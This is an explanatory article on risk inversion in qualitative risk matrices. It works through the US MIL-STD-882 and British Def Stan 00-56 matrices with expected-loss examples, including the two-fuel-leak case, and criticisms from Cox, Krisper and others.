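# Risk inversion in qualitative risk matrices

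## How a risk matrix ranks hazards and what a risk inversion is

A risk matrix is a table that safety engineers and managers use to decide which hazards to deal with first. One side lists categories of severity (how bad one occurrence would be), the other lists categories of frequency (how often it is likely to happen), and each cell contains a priority. The user rates a hazard on both scales and reads the priority from the cell where the ratings meet. Risk matrices are popular partly because they need little arithmetic and can be used when data are scarce.

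A risk inversion occurs when a matrix ranks one hazard above another that costs more over the years. This can happen even when every rating is correct and the lower-ranked hazard costs several times as much.

### From a hazard to a priority

Ranking a hazard starts with describing it. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882C, System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), a standard that many organisations copied, defines a hazard as a condition that is prerequisite to a mishap, its word for an accident. Fuel pooling beneath an engine would be a hazard under this definition.

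The assessor then picks a severity category. The 1993 standard has four: catastrophic (death, loss of the system or severe environmental damage), critical (severe injury or major damage), marginal (minor injury or damage) and negligible (anything less). The assessor rates the worst credible mishap that the hazard could cause, but assessors can disagree about the rating. A fire may hurt nobody or kill many people, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guidance page for defence projects, says it can be hard to choose which combination of likelihood and consequence to enter.

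The American standard has five frequency levels (frequent, probable, occasional, remote and improbable) and defines them in words. For example, an occasional hazard is likely to occur some time in the life of an item, while a remote one is unlikely but possible. The British guidance warns that experts who know the matrix may lower their frequency estimates, consciously or not, so that a hazard gets less scrutiny from management.

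The assessor uses the two ratings to look up the risk class in the matrix. The table below comes from Issue 2 of Def Stan 00-56, a British defence standard, and the UK Ministry of Defence reprints it as an example. Its rows show severity and its columns show frequency. Class A is the most serious and class D the least.

| | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable | Incredible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
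| Catastrophic | A | A | A | B | C | C |
| Critical | A | A | B | C | C | D |
| Marginal | A | B | C | C | D | D |
| Negligible | B | C | C | D | D | D |

A remote, catastrophic hazard and a frequent, negligible one both fall in class B. The assessor rates every hazard this way, sorts the list by class and deals with the highest class first. Early in a project, the sorted list is a rough guide to which hazards need closer analysis. Later, it may determine how senior a manager must be to accept a given risk. Organisations also use matrices to justify a proposal, or to show by a second rating that a safeguard has worked, as Pickering and Cowley note in *Risk matrices: implied accuracy and false assumptions*.

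### The MIL-STD-882 series and the spread of the matrix

The military form grew out of dissatisfaction with building an aircraft, flying it, and correcting the design after accidents, a practice the Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) calls "fly-fix-fly". In 1962 the US Air Force issued a safety specification for ballistic missiles that already sorted hazards by severity. A broader specification followed in 1963, and MIL-STD-882, which applied to all the armed services, followed in July 1969.

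That first edition had no matrix. Neither did MIL-STD-882A of 1977, according to McAllister and Turner's *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, a 2005 briefing by an Air Force officer and a Raytheon engineer. The 1977 edition did add levels of probability, which a matrix also needs, because it made the acceptance of risk a criterion for safety programmes and severity alone was not enough to judge whether a risk was acceptable. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882A, System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) also suggested assigning numbers to the severity and probability categories, combining the numbers mathematically and ranking the hazards by the result.

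MIL-STD-882B introduced matrices in 1984, as examples in an appendix. MIL-STD-882C, in 1993, printed several samples, some with numerical bands. In principle these were only guidance, but if a contract cited the standard by number and specified nothing further, the first sample became the required tool for ranking hazards. In February 2000, MIL-STD-882D attached numbers to the probability levels for an individual item. Frequent meant above one in ten, remote meant between one in a million and one in a thousand, and improbable meant below one in a million. McAllister and Turner write on a slide that these numbers were "Done by committee (like a camel)". There were too few levels to move by one power of ten each time, so the committee skipped from a thousandth to a millionth, a figure from the munitions world that seemed unapproachable.

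The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E, System Safety* (2012) restored detailed task descriptions that the 2000 edition had dropped and raised the dollar values in the severity categories. The version in force is the U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1, Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The Air Force's May 2026 supplement for its AEDC test complex still starts from that standard's matrix but merges the Medium and Low classes into a single Low class.

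Civilian use is at least as wide. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the article that set off the modern criticism, described their use in terrorism risk analysis, highway construction, office buildings, climate change and corporate risk management. Cox credited MIL-STD-882C and the Australian and New Zealand standard AS/NZS 4360 with encouraging their adoption. Matrices also appear in international, Norwegian and American standards for the oil and gas industry. Cox found little research that rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions, and a later petroleum-industry paper, summarised in the Society of Petroleum Engineers' magazine JPT, found no published study showing that they do.

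### Expected loss

Judging whether a matrix has put two hazards in the wrong order requires another ranking to compare it with. That ranking is usually by expected loss, which is frequency multiplied by loss per occurrence. Two invented hazards at a vehicle depot serve as an example.

- Minor collisions: 12 a year × $1,500 each = $18,000 a year.
- A major fire: 0.008 a year (one in 125 years) × $9,000,000 = $72,000 a year.

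The fire has four times the expected loss of the collisions, although most managers at the depot will never see a fire during their careers. The $72,000 is a long-run average, and the loss in any single year will not equal it. Some people would therefore give the fire more weight than its average cost implies. The case of earthquake damage, near the end, addresses that concern, and expected loss is the standard until then.

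When a hazard can have several outcomes, the loss per occurrence has to be an average over them. The 1993 standard instead bases severity on the worst credible mishap, so an assessor who follows it correctly may depart from expected loss before using the matrix.

### What the categories leave out

Calculating expected loss requires multiplication, which is meaningful only for values on a ratio scale. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, relies here on a classification of scales by the psychologist S. S. Stevens. A ratio scale, such as weight or distance, has a true zero, so one value can be twice another. An ordinal scale gives only the order of its values. School grades are ordinal, and so are the categories of a risk matrix. Critical is worse than marginal, but the labels don't specify by how much.

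Numbering the categories does not change this. Suppose a company numbers its severity and frequency categories from 1 to 4 and multiplies the two ratings. A hazard rated 3 on both scales scores 9 and ranks above a hazard rated 2 on one scale and 4 on the other, which scores 8. If the company relabels the top category as 5, the second hazard scores 10 and ranks higher, even though the hazards and the order of the categories are the same as before.

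Many organisations define each category as a band of numerical values. The British guidance describes the common arrangement, in which neighbouring bands differ by a power of ten. Def Stan's example table has only words, so the values used here are illustrative. Negligible means a loss of $1,000 to $10,000 per occurrence, marginal $10,000 to $100,000, critical $100,000 to $1 million, and catastrophic $1 million to $10 million. Frequent means 10 to 100 occurrences a year, probable means 1 to 10, and each further category is ten times less frequent, down to incredible, which means one occurrence in 1,000 to 10,000 years.

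Frequency and severity can each vary by a factor of ten within one cell of such a matrix, so the expected losses of two hazards in the same cell can differ by a factor of 100. The UK Ministry of Defence cites this spread as proof that the tool is coarse. This loss of information is called range compression, and grouping cells into classes adds to it. With the assumed bands, class C covers expected losses from $100 to $100,000 a year. The remote band in MIL-STD-882D was wider than any of the assumed bands, spanning a factor of 1,000 in probability.

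Finer colouring cannot eliminate risk inversions. Combinations of frequency and severity with the same expected loss form a line of equal risk. On ordinary axes this line is a curve, because halving the frequency means the severity must double to keep the expected loss the same. On logarithmic axes, where each power of ten takes up the same distance, it is a straight diagonal. The cells of a matrix are rectangles, so any border between two classes runs in steps along their edges. It cannot match a line of equal risk, and some points always end up on the wrong side. For example, twenty-five events a year at $2,000 each and eight a year at $6,250 each both come to $50,000, but the first hazard is frequent and negligible, class B, and the second is probable and negligible, class C.

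### Inversions, ties and a test

A risk inversion is a pair of hazards in which the matrix ranks the one with the smaller expected loss higher. Some papers, including *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, call it ranking reversal. At the depot, collisions are frequent and negligible, which puts them in class B, while a fire is improbable and catastrophic, which puts it in class C. A manager who follows the matrix would therefore deal with the collisions first, although their expected loss is $18,000 and the fire's is $72,000.

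A tie is a pair of hazards in the same class with different expected losses. For example, ninety collisions a year at $9,000 each would cost $810,000, but they would be in class B along with the collisions that cost $18,000. Users can see a tie and look for a way to break it. In the 1993 standard, the Department of Defense tells assessors to separate hazards with the same index by their effect on the mission and by social, economic and political factors. An inversion is harder to notice because the two hazards have different labels, so a user who trusts the labels has no reason to look again.

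Anyone who knows the bands can check a matrix for inversions before rating a single hazard. The lowest expected loss in a cell is the bottom of its frequency band times the bottom of its severity band, and the highest is top times top. If the matrix ranks cell A above cell B, an inversion is possible whenever the lowest expected loss in A is below the highest in B. The same comparison works for whole classes. On the assumed bands, the Def Stan table gives these ranges:

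| Risk class | Lowest expected loss per year | Highest expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | $1 billion |
| B | $10,000 | $1 million |
| C | $100 | $100,000 |
| D | $0.10 | $1,000 |

Each class overlaps the next, so inversions are possible between A and B, between B and C, and between C and D. Classes two steps apart meet at most at a single value, so no inversion is possible between them. The matrix therefore more than meets a condition that Cox named weak consistency, which requires every hazard in the top class to have a larger expected loss than every hazard in the bottom class. A matrix of this kind can do little better, because with power-of-ten bands the classes of the Def Stan table follow the diagonals exactly.

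The test shows only whether inversions are possible. Their frequency depends on where the real hazards lie within their cells. The test also assumes that the assessor has put each hazard in the correct cell, and it requires numerical band limits, which someone must supply if the categories are defined only in words. Open-ended bands weaken a matrix further. For example, a probability level defined as anything below one in a million has no lower limit above zero, so the lowest expected loss in its cells is zero, and any cell ranked below them can contain a worse hazard.

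How people list hazards can also change the result. The UK Ministry of Defence warns of "accident splitting", in which one safety issue becomes two or more accidents, each apparently less risky. If the depot lists its 12 collisions a year as six reversing collisions and six forward ones, each entry drops from frequent to probable and from class B to class C, although the total cost is still $18,000.

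### The two directions

A risk matrix can rank a small, frequent hazard above a rare one with greater expected loss, as it does with the depot's collisions and fire. It can also rank a rare hazard with a large loss above a frequent one with greater expected loss. Suppose the depot also faces a building collapse once in 80 years, at $1.2 million, and nine tool breakages a year, at $9,000 each. The collapse is remote and catastrophic, which puts it in class B, above the breakages, which are probable and negligible and fall in class C. Yet the breakages have an expected loss of $81,000 a year, compared with $15,000 for the collapse.

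The sample matrix in MIL-STD-882D leaned strongly towards this second kind. Its 20 cells were numbered from 1, the most serious, to 20, with improbable catastrophes at 12 and frequent negligible mishaps at 13. An improbable event had a probability below one in a million, and a frequent one above one in ten. For these two cells to be in the right order by expected loss, the catastrophe must therefore cost more than 100,000 times as much as the negligible mishap, or more than $500 million if the mishap costs $5,000.

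Correcting inversions in one direction can worsen those in the other. A manager troubled by the fire's low rank might promote the improbable, catastrophic cell of the Def Stan table from C to B, which would put the fire in the same class as the collisions. Before the change, the worst inversion between classes B and C was just under tenfold on the assumed bands. But the promoted cell also holds hazards with expected losses as low as $1,000 a year, while the probable, negligible hazards still in class C have expected losses of up to $100,000 a year. After the change, a rare hazard could outrank a frequent one with nearly 100 times its expected loss.

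## Two fuel leaks: small hourly spills and a larger weekly one

The best-known published example of a risk inversion compares two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Krisper gives the details and credits the example to Cox. An ounce of jet fuel, by weight, is a little over two tablespoons, and 10 pounds is about a gallon and a half.

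- Small leak: 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 spills a week × 1 ounce = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds a week.
- Weekly leak: 1 spill a week × 10 pounds = 10 pounds a week.

The small hourly leak loses more than five times as much fuel as the weekly one. Krisper rates both leaks for environmental damage under MIL-STD-882C. Both arguably belong in the top frequency category, "frequent". The severity of a one-ounce spill is "negligible", while that of a 10-pound spill is "marginal" or even "critical". In one of the standard's three sample matrices, these ratings make the small leak a MEDIUM risk and the weekly leak a HIGH risk.

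The matrix therefore ranks the larger weekly leak first and underrates the small hourly one. This is the reverse of what it does with the depot's collisions and fire.

In this sample matrix, the risk class determines who decides on a risk that remains after safeguards. A HIGH risk goes to the service acquisition executive, and a MEDIUM one goes to the program executive officer, a level below. Severity also matters by itself, because a contract that cites only the standard's number requires the contractor to log every hazard initially rated catastrophic, critical or marginal. The small leak is rated negligible, so the contractor could leave it out of the log even though it loses 2,730 pounds of fuel a year.

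Counting the loss in pounds assumes that every pound does the same harm. That may be false, since a gallon and a half might reach a drain while two tablespoons evaporate on the concrete. If a pound from the weekly leak did more than 5.25 times as much damage as a pound from the small one, the matrix would have the order right. (Whether a large single loss deserves extra weight beyond the damage it does is a separate question, left to the case of earthquake damage.)

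### Why the order comes out wrong

The weekly spill is 160 times as large as a small one, but the small spills happen 840 times as often, so their expected loss is 5.25 times as large (840/160). The matrix represents the factor of 160 as a difference of one or two severity categories but does not represent the factor of 840 at all.

Part of the reason is that assessors judge severity per event. They consider the worst credible mishap, which here is the loss of a single ounce, so the other 839 spills that week don't affect the severity rating. This isn't wrong in itself, because expected loss also starts from the loss per occurrence, but it means that only the frequency rating can reflect the repetition.

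The frequency rating cannot do so, because the top band has no upper limit. For an individual item, the Department of Defense describes a frequent hazard only as one "likely to occur frequently". Another of its sample matrices has optional numerical limits, which put everything above 0.1 in this category. The two leaks have rates of 840 and 1 spills per week, so both are frequent. Using a probability instead of a rate would not help, because the chance of at least one spill in a given week cannot exceed 1, and both leaks are already at or near 1.

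The matrix ranks the weekly leak above the one-ounce spills, which is correct only if the spills happen fewer than 160 times a week, or roughly once an hour. Above that rate the spills lose more fuel, but their rating stays the same however often they happen. At one spill every ten seconds, they would lose 3,780 pounds a week and still be rated frequent and negligible. A fivefold error is modest for a tool in which a single cell can span a factor of 100, but the "frequent" band has no upper limit, so the error can grow indefinitely.

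One remedy is to add categories above "frequent". In its standard on risk assessment techniques, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2019) advises that the likelihood scale cover the range of risks that users will rate. Yet the top level in its partial example is "Expected to occur within weeks", which would again put both leaks in the same category.

Even a scale with enough steps may rank this pair in the wrong order. Suppose every band covers a factor of ten, a value on a limit belongs to the band above, and one step in frequency counts as much as one step in severity. If the assessor works in spills per hour and ounces, the small leak is three bands higher in frequency and two lower in severity, so it correctly ranks first. If the assessor works in spills per week and pounds, the small leak is only two bands higher in frequency and three lower in severity, and the inversion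 returns because the change of units has moved the band limits.

### Other ratings for the weekly leak

Krisper calls the frequency ratings arguable, and the weekly leak's rating is the easier one to dispute. The Department of Defense defines each frequency level twice, once for an individual item and once for a fleet. For an individual item, a probable event will occur several times in the item's life. A weekly leak on an aircraft with a 20-year life would occur about 1,000 times, so frequent seems the better label. For a fleet, however, frequent means "continuously experienced" and probable means "will occur frequently". A leak that happens once a week somewhere in a fleet sounds more like probable, while five spills an hour are close to continuous. Krisper does not specify whether the leaks come from one item or many.

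The ordinary meanings of the words give an assessor little help. *MIL-STD-882E* uses the same five main probability words. In a survey reported in *Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns of Risk Assessment*, people placed these words on a 100-point line, on average putting "frequent" at 72.0 and "probable" at 68.2.

Assessors can disagree even when the limits are numerical. The Department of Defense lets them express probability per unit of time, per event, per item or per activity, and it does not say which of these its sample limits use. One leak a week is 0.14 a day, which is above 0.1 and therefore frequent. It is also 0.006 an hour, which is between 0.001 and 0.01 and therefore occasional, two levels lower.

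The table below compares the two leaks under different ratings of the weekly leak. The small leak is always rated frequent and negligible, which makes it MEDIUM.

| Frequency of the weekly leak | Severity: negligible | Severity: marginal | Severity: critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | MEDIUM (tie) | HIGH (inversion) | HIGH (inversion) |
| Probable | LOW (correct order) | MEDIUM (tie) | HIGH (inversion) |
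| Occasional | LOW (correct order) | MEDIUM (tie) | HIGH (inversion) |

If 10 pounds of fuel (a gallon and a half) does critical damage, the inversion occurs under all three frequency ratings. If the damage is marginal, the inversion occurs only if the assessor rates the weekly leak frequent; otherwise the two leaks tie at MEDIUM. The small leak ranks first only if the assessor considers the damage from 10 pounds less than minor and also rates the weekly leak below frequent. A careful assessor could therefore easily reach the inverted ranking, although the standard does not require it.

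Another assumption is that the leaks threaten only the environment. If a one-ounce spill could credibly start a fire, the assessor would have to rate the fire, and the small leak would no longer be negligible.

### One leak or 840 spills

The small leak's rating depends on what counts as one mishap. The Department of Defense defines a mishap as an unplanned "event or series of events", so an assessor could reasonably record a week's 840 spills as one continuous leak. If 10 pounds is marginal, the combined 52.5 pounds would raise the small leak's severity to at least marginal.

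But the assessor now also has to reconsider the frequency. A continuous leak that starts once in the life of an aircraft and runs until a mechanic repairs it is arguably occasional. If the total loss is marginal, an occasional leak stays MEDIUM, and it reaches HIGH only if the loss is critical. Grouping the spills raises the severity rating but may lower the frequency rating, so it doesn't reliably correct the order.

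Grouping both hazards over the same period works better. Each leak then counts as one event a week, with the small leak losing 52.5 pounds and the larger one 10. The small leak now gets the same frequency rating and at least as high a severity rating, so at worst the two tie. However, an assessor who adds up weekly losses for every hazard has already calculated the expected losses, and can rank the hazards without a matrix.

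Splitting a hazard raises the same difficulty. Suppose the 840 spills come from 840 separate fittings, each of which loses one ounce a week. If the matrix classes a weekly leak as frequent, each fitting is a frequent, negligible hazard. Listing the fittings separately produces 840 MEDIUM entries, while listing them together produces one. At the depot, splitting the collisions in two moved each half down a class. Here the class stays the same because the top frequency band is open-ended and includes both one spill a week and 840. A manager who reads only the classes therefore cannot tell one leaking fitting from 840.

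The IEC acknowledges that users cannot add up the risks in a matrix, for example to decide whether a low risk identified several times is equivalent to a medium one. It also warns that frequent, low-impact risks can have large cumulative consequences, and suggests analysing them as well as the rare, severe ones, because the two kinds may need quite different treatment. The UK Ministry of Defence likewise cautions that a matrix deals with safety issues one at a time and does not help users understand the total exposure.

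There is also no agreed way to decide how finely to divide hazards. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, no single interpretation of the right level is correct, so different analysts will produce different lists. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference publisher, notes that equivalent facilities can show different numbers of hazardous phenomena in their risk grids, depending on how analysts combine the phenomena.

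The IEC advises defining the grouping before ranking anything and applying it consistently. This makes it harder to regroup a hazard afterwards to get a more convenient class, but it does not settle which grouping to choose. A rule that counts every fuel release as a separate mishap would be consistent and would still produce the inversion every time.

### Adapting the definitions

A defender of the standard could reply that it is meant to be adapted before use. The Department of Defense says that programmes will generally have to adapt the severity categories and must define major and minor environmental damage. It also says that the probability words may need changing to suit the number of items, that the size of the fleet should be defined, and that its sample matrices "do not fit all programs". In his example, Krisper applies the general definitions to a problem for which a real programme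 might have written its own.

Suitable definitions can put the leaks in the right order, but they have to change the severity and frequency scales together. Suppose a programme bases severity on the fuel lost in a week and sets the limit between marginal and critical at 20 pounds. The small leak becomes critical and the weekly one stays marginal. If the assessor still rates both as frequent, they tie at HIGH. The assessor has also counted the small leak's repetition twice, once in the weekly total and once in the frequency.

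The standard's definition of probability suggests a way round this. It refers to the probability that a hazard "will be created" during the planned life of the system. On this reading, the hazard is a condition such as a worn seal, and the seal wears out once, however much fuel escapes afterwards. Severity is then the total fuel lost before someone repairs the leak.

Suppose that both leaks are occasional in this sense, that each runs for four weeks, and that the programme treats a loss of more than 100 pounds as critical and a smaller one as marginal. The hourly leak loses 210 pounds and is rated HIGH, while the weekly leak loses 40 pounds and is rated MEDIUM, so the order is correct. But if the programme reads probability this way and still judges severity by the single spill, the result is worse than in the original example, because the hourly leak drops to LOW while the weekly leak is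 still MEDIUM or HIGH.

The scheme that works requires an estimate of how long each leak will run, and someone has to recognise that need before rating begins. The Department of Defense's list of terms to define does not include the period over which assessors should add up damage. A programme could therefore define minor damage in exact pounds, as instructed, and still rate the small leak by each one-ounce spill instead of by the total over time.

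## One pair of hazards in the three sample matrices of MIL-STD-882C

The fuel leak example used only one of the three sample matrices in MIL-STD-882C, and an assessor could dispute its ratings. An assessor can look up the two invented hazards below in all three, and their ratings are harder to dispute because their probabilities and losses are stated. The money values are illustrative, because the 1993 standard defines severity only in words.

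- Hazard S (small loss): 0.2 × $150,000 = $30,000.
- Hazard L (large loss): 0.0005 × $200 million = $100,000.

Each probability is the chance of an accident during the life of a single aircraft, so the expected losses are also per aircraft life. The expected loss from L is more than three times that from S, but two of the matrices rank S above L, and the third puts them in the same class.

### Categories and limits

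The next edition, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (2000), suggests money limits for the severity categories, shown here beside the 1993 definitions.

| Severity category | Definition in 1993 | Money limits in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death, loss of the system or severe environmental damage | Over $1 million |
| 2 Critical | Severe injury or illness, or major damage | $200,000 to $1 million |
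| 3 Marginal | Minor injury, illness or damage | $10,000 to $200,000 |
| 4 Negligible | Anything less | $2,000 to $10,000 |

By these limits, S is marginal and L is catastrophic. The catastrophic category has no upper limit, so an accident that costs $1.1 million gets the same severity rating as L.

The next table sets the Department of Defense's two wordings of each probability level beside the example limits from one of the sample matrices.

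| Probability level | Individual item | Fleet | Example limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Likely to happen frequently | Happens continuously | Above 0.1 |
| B Probable | Several times in its life | Frequently | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| C Occasional | Likely at some time in its life | Several times | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| D Remote | Unlikely but possible | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect | 0.000001 to 0.001 |
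| E Improbable | Can be assumed never to happen | Unlikely but possible | Below 0.000001 |

"Probable" and "occasional" each cover one power of ten. "Remote" covers three.

The verbal definitions also conflict with the numerical limits. In the 2000 edition, the Department of Defense explicitly applied the same limits to the life of one item. By definition, a "probable" event therefore happens several times in that life but has at most a one-in-ten chance of happening at all.

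### The pair in each matrix

The three matrices have the same 20 cells and differ in what they put in them.

- The coded matrix identifies each cell by its severity number and probability letter, from 1A to 4E. It has four classes: unacceptable, undesirable, acceptable with review and acceptable without review. For an undesirable hazard, the managing activity (usually the government office buying the system) must decide what to do.
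- The numbered matrix gives each cell its own index, from 1 for the highest risk to 20 for the lowest. The Department of Defense says it assigned these "somewhat arbitrarily". Indices 1 to 5 are unacceptable, 6 to 9 undesirable, 10 to 17 acceptable with review, and 18 to 20 acceptable without review.
- The authority matrix is the one used for the fuel leaks. Its classes, HIGH, MEDIUM and LOW, determine who may accept a risk.

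Each cell in the table below gives the class in the coded matrix, then the index in the numbered matrix, then the class in the authority matrix. "Review" means acceptable with review, and "acceptable" means acceptable without it.

| | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Marginal | 4 Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Unacceptable, 1, HIGH | Unacceptable, 3, HIGH | Unacceptable, 7, HIGH (hazard S) | Review, 13, MEDIUM |
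| B Probable | Unacceptable, 2, HIGH | Unacceptable, 5, HIGH | Undesirable, 9, MEDIUM | Review, 16, LOW |
| C Occasional | Unacceptable, 4, HIGH | Undesirable, 6, HIGH | Undesirable, 11, MEDIUM | Acceptable, 18, LOW |
| D Remote | Undesirable, 8, HIGH (hazard L) | Undesirable, 10, MEDIUM | Review, 14, LOW | Acceptable, 19, LOW |
| E Improbable | Review, 12, MEDIUM | Review, 15, LOW | Review, 17, LOW | Acceptable, 20, LOW |

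In the coded matrix, which is the standard's default, S is unacceptable and L is only undesirable. The Department of Defense suggests that a hazard in S's cell might need immediate correction, while the programme would track one in L's cell for possible correction.

The numbered matrix ranks S just ahead, at 7 against 8. Both hazards are rated undesirable, so the difference matters only to a manager who works down the list in order. The authority matrix rates both HIGH, so the same executive decides on both. The pair is therefore inverted in two of the matrices and tied in the third.

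These results depend on the numerical limits. An accident with a 0.2 chance in an aircraft's life is hardly "likely to occur frequently", so an assessor who went by the words might rate S occasional. If L stayed remote, it would rank above S in the numbered matrix (8 against 11) and the authority matrix (HIGH against MEDIUM), and the two would tie in the coded matrix. But the same assessor might well rate L improbable, since its chance is one in 2,000. S would then again be one class higher than L in the coded matrix and one place higher in the numbered matrix, and the two would tie at MEDIUM in the authority matrix.

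### The same ratings at a much lower probability

Suppose that L's probability is 0.000002 instead of 0.0005. Its expected loss falls from $100,000 to $400, but the new probability is still above one in a million, so L is still remote and keeps the same ratings. S now has 75 times the expected loss of L. The coded and numbered matrices happen to rank the two hazards correctly, while the authority matrix still sends both to the most senior official.

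The two expected losses are equal when L's probability is 0.00015. This lies inside the "remote" band, so no fixed order of the two cells can be correct for every remote probability L might have. Swapping indices 7 and 8 would correct the original pair, but it would also rank L first when L's expected loss was $400.

The swap would even raise the worst possible error for these two losses. With S first, the largest inversion occurs when L's probability is just under 0.001 and its expected loss is almost $200,000, nearly seven times that of S. With L first, it occurs when L's probability is just above one in a million and its expected loss is about $200. The expected loss of S is then about 150 times that of L.

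The money limits of the 2000 edition make it possible to compare the width of whole cells. For critical hazards, the ranges of expected loss are:

- Probable: $2,000 to $100,000, a factor of 50.
- Occasional: $200 to $10,000, a factor of 50.
- Remote: $0.20 to $1,000, a factor of 5,000.

Calculated probabilities can differ widely within this band. *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), a conference presentation by a safety specialist at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, includes several such calculations. A fault tree (a diagram that combines the probabilities of component failures) for a gun firing inadvertently gives a probability of 0.000108. Simulation and test data for a different failure give 0.0000013. Smith rates both remote, although the first is 83 times as probable as the second.

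The wide band also allows inversions between the top and bottom classes of the authority matrix. A $2 million accident with a probability of 0.000002 is rated HIGH (remote and catastrophic), although its expected loss is $4. A $9,000 accident with a probability of 0.09 is rated LOW (probable and negligible), although its expected loss is $810. The authority matrix therefore fails Cox's test of weak consistency. The other two matrices pass with the same money limits, because every hazard in their top class has an expected loss of at least $1,000 and every hazard in their bottom class has an expected loss of at most $100.

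One remedy is to make the bands equal, but this does not correct the order of S and L in the US Air Force's *Airworthiness Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2020). It keeps the indices from 1 to 20 but measures probability per flying hour or per sortie, and its "remote" band covers a single power of ten, from one in a million to one in 100,000. If the aircraft flies 10,000 hours in its life, S has a probability of about 2 in 100,000 per hour, which is occasional, while L has one of 5 in 100 million, which is improbable. S gets index 11 and L gets 12, so S is still one place ahead. L has moved from the wide band into the lowest one, which extends down to zero.

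### One aircraft or a fleet

McAllister and Turner note that the 1993 standard does not specify whether its example limits apply to an individual item or a fleet. The choice can reverse the order of S and L.

A fleet of 600 aircraft will almost certainly have at least one S accident, so S remains frequent. The chance of at least one L accident is about 0.26, so L also becomes frequent and moves from cell 1D to 1A. The numbered matrix now correctly ranks L first, with a 1 against a 7 for S. Both hazards are unacceptable in the coded matrix and HIGH in the authority matrix.

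At the lower probability of 0.000002 per aircraft, the chance of an L accident somewhere in the fleet is about 0.0012. This falls in the occasional category and gives L an index of 4. L still ranks ahead of S, which is now wrong because S has 75 times the expected loss. Counting the whole fleet multiplies both expected losses by 600, so their order does not change. Counting by fleet therefore corrects the numbered matrix's single-aircraft error at the higher probability but introduces an error at the lower one.

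The fleet wording is no easier to apply. Smith's example is the US military's mine-resistant MRAP vehicles, which had 751 rollovers in just under five years in a fielded fleet of about 20,000. Smith rates rollovers "occasional", meaning they will happen several times across the fleet, though 751 accidents could as easily count as "frequent". Dividing the rollovers by the number of vehicles gives 0.038, which is "probable" under the example limits. Only 21 of the rollovers were fatal, and the same division for those gives 0.00105, which is barely within the "occasional" range.

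### Cells with different instructions

The coded and numbered matrices use the same four classes, but they disagree about three cells.

| Cell | Coded matrix | Numbered matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 3A: frequent, marginal | Unacceptable | Undesirable (index 7) |
| 2D: remote, critical | Undesirable | Acceptable with review (index 10) |
| 3C: occasional, marginal | Undesirable | Acceptable with review (index 11) |

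The coded matrix is one class stricter each time. Hazard S is in cell 3A, so a programme that uses the coded matrix has to treat it as unacceptable, while one that uses the numbered matrix can leave the decision about the same hazard to the managing activity.

Expected loss does not determine which instruction is better, because one class cannot suit every hazard in cell 2D. Under the dollar limits in the 2000 edition, those hazards have expected losses from 20 cents to $1,000.

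### Caveats and safeguards in the standard

The Department of Defense presents the matrices as examples. The managing activity and the contractor must agree on a suitable method for each system and describe it in the safety plan, and the managing activity may approve a different technique. A programme could split "remote" into three levels, or rank S and L by expected loss, and still comply.

Some programmes have not used this freedom. Reliabilityweb's *Risk Management in Military Aviation*, an article by an engineer at an Air Force contractor, says that every aircraft type the author had encountered used the suggested severity limits. It compares the T-38 trainer, which originally cost about $800,000 and has ejection seats, with the E-6, a communications aircraft that cost $142 million and often carries more than 20 people with no safe way out. For both, the acceptable probability of a safety-critical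 failure was one in a million flight hours. At that rate, a million flight hours would on average lead to the loss of one $800,000 trainer or one $142 million E-6, not counting the crew. This is one engineer's experience, but it suggests that programmes can easily come to treat a standard's examples as rules. The Air Force Safety Agency's handbook of July 2000, published after the new edition of the standard, still included two example matrices and an example authority matrix.

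Although its indices are arbitrary, the numbered matrix has the advantage of giving every cell a different one. If a programme instead numbers its categories and multiplies the numbers, different cells can get the same score, as in 2 × 6 = 3 × 4. The Department of Defense chose different indices to avoid such ties because it says they hide information needed to set priorities. But the indices cannot distinguish between hazards in the same cell. L has an index of 8 at either probability, although its expected loss is $100,000 at one and $400 at the other.

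The standard ranks hazards with the same index by their "risk impact", meaning their mission, social, economic and political effects. For example, a small release of radioactive material might cause no direct damage but still do a programme great social and political harm. An appendix adds the case of a hazardous material that, even without an accident, would contaminate the environment, affect people's health and leave waste needing special treatment. Such a material may deserve attention before a design fault that could destroy a system.

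Risk impact could break the tie between S and L in the authority matrix, since economic consequences include the size of the loss. Because it applies only to equal ratings, it cannot correct an inversion, and it has no effect in the other two matrices, where S and L already have different indices.

Rules that do not depend on the matrix still give L some protection. The contractor must control catastrophic and critical hazards through design changes or safety devices, and may not rely only on warnings, procedures or training. If that is impossible, it must recommend alternatives to the managing activity. S is marginal, so this rule does not cover it unless the managing activity extends it. The Department of Defense also considers severity alone generally sufficient for assessing risk early in the design. Ranking by severity would put L first at either probability, even when its expected loss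 is only $400.

### Criticism and repairs within the US military

In *Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, a US Army Research Laboratory report that does not represent official Army policy, Guzie (2000) criticised a chart with the same cells as the authority matrix. Guzie objected mainly to the straight diagonal of MEDIUM cells. Lines of equal risk are curves on evenly spaced axes, so a straight diagonal leaves too many cells above it. Eight of the chart's 20 cells are HIGH. Guzie thought the military might be spending time and money on threats and hazards whose risk it had overestimated.

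The lower-probability version of L supports the complaint about HIGH, since a hazard with an expected loss of $400 goes to the most senior official. Guzie's explanation is less convincing. Guzie acknowledges that a straight diagonal is correct on logarithmic axes, but maintains that nobody had specified such axes and that the standard gave no numerical guidance. This explanation overlooks the example limits in the coded matrix, which are powers of ten. For hazards such as L, unequal steps cause the problem.

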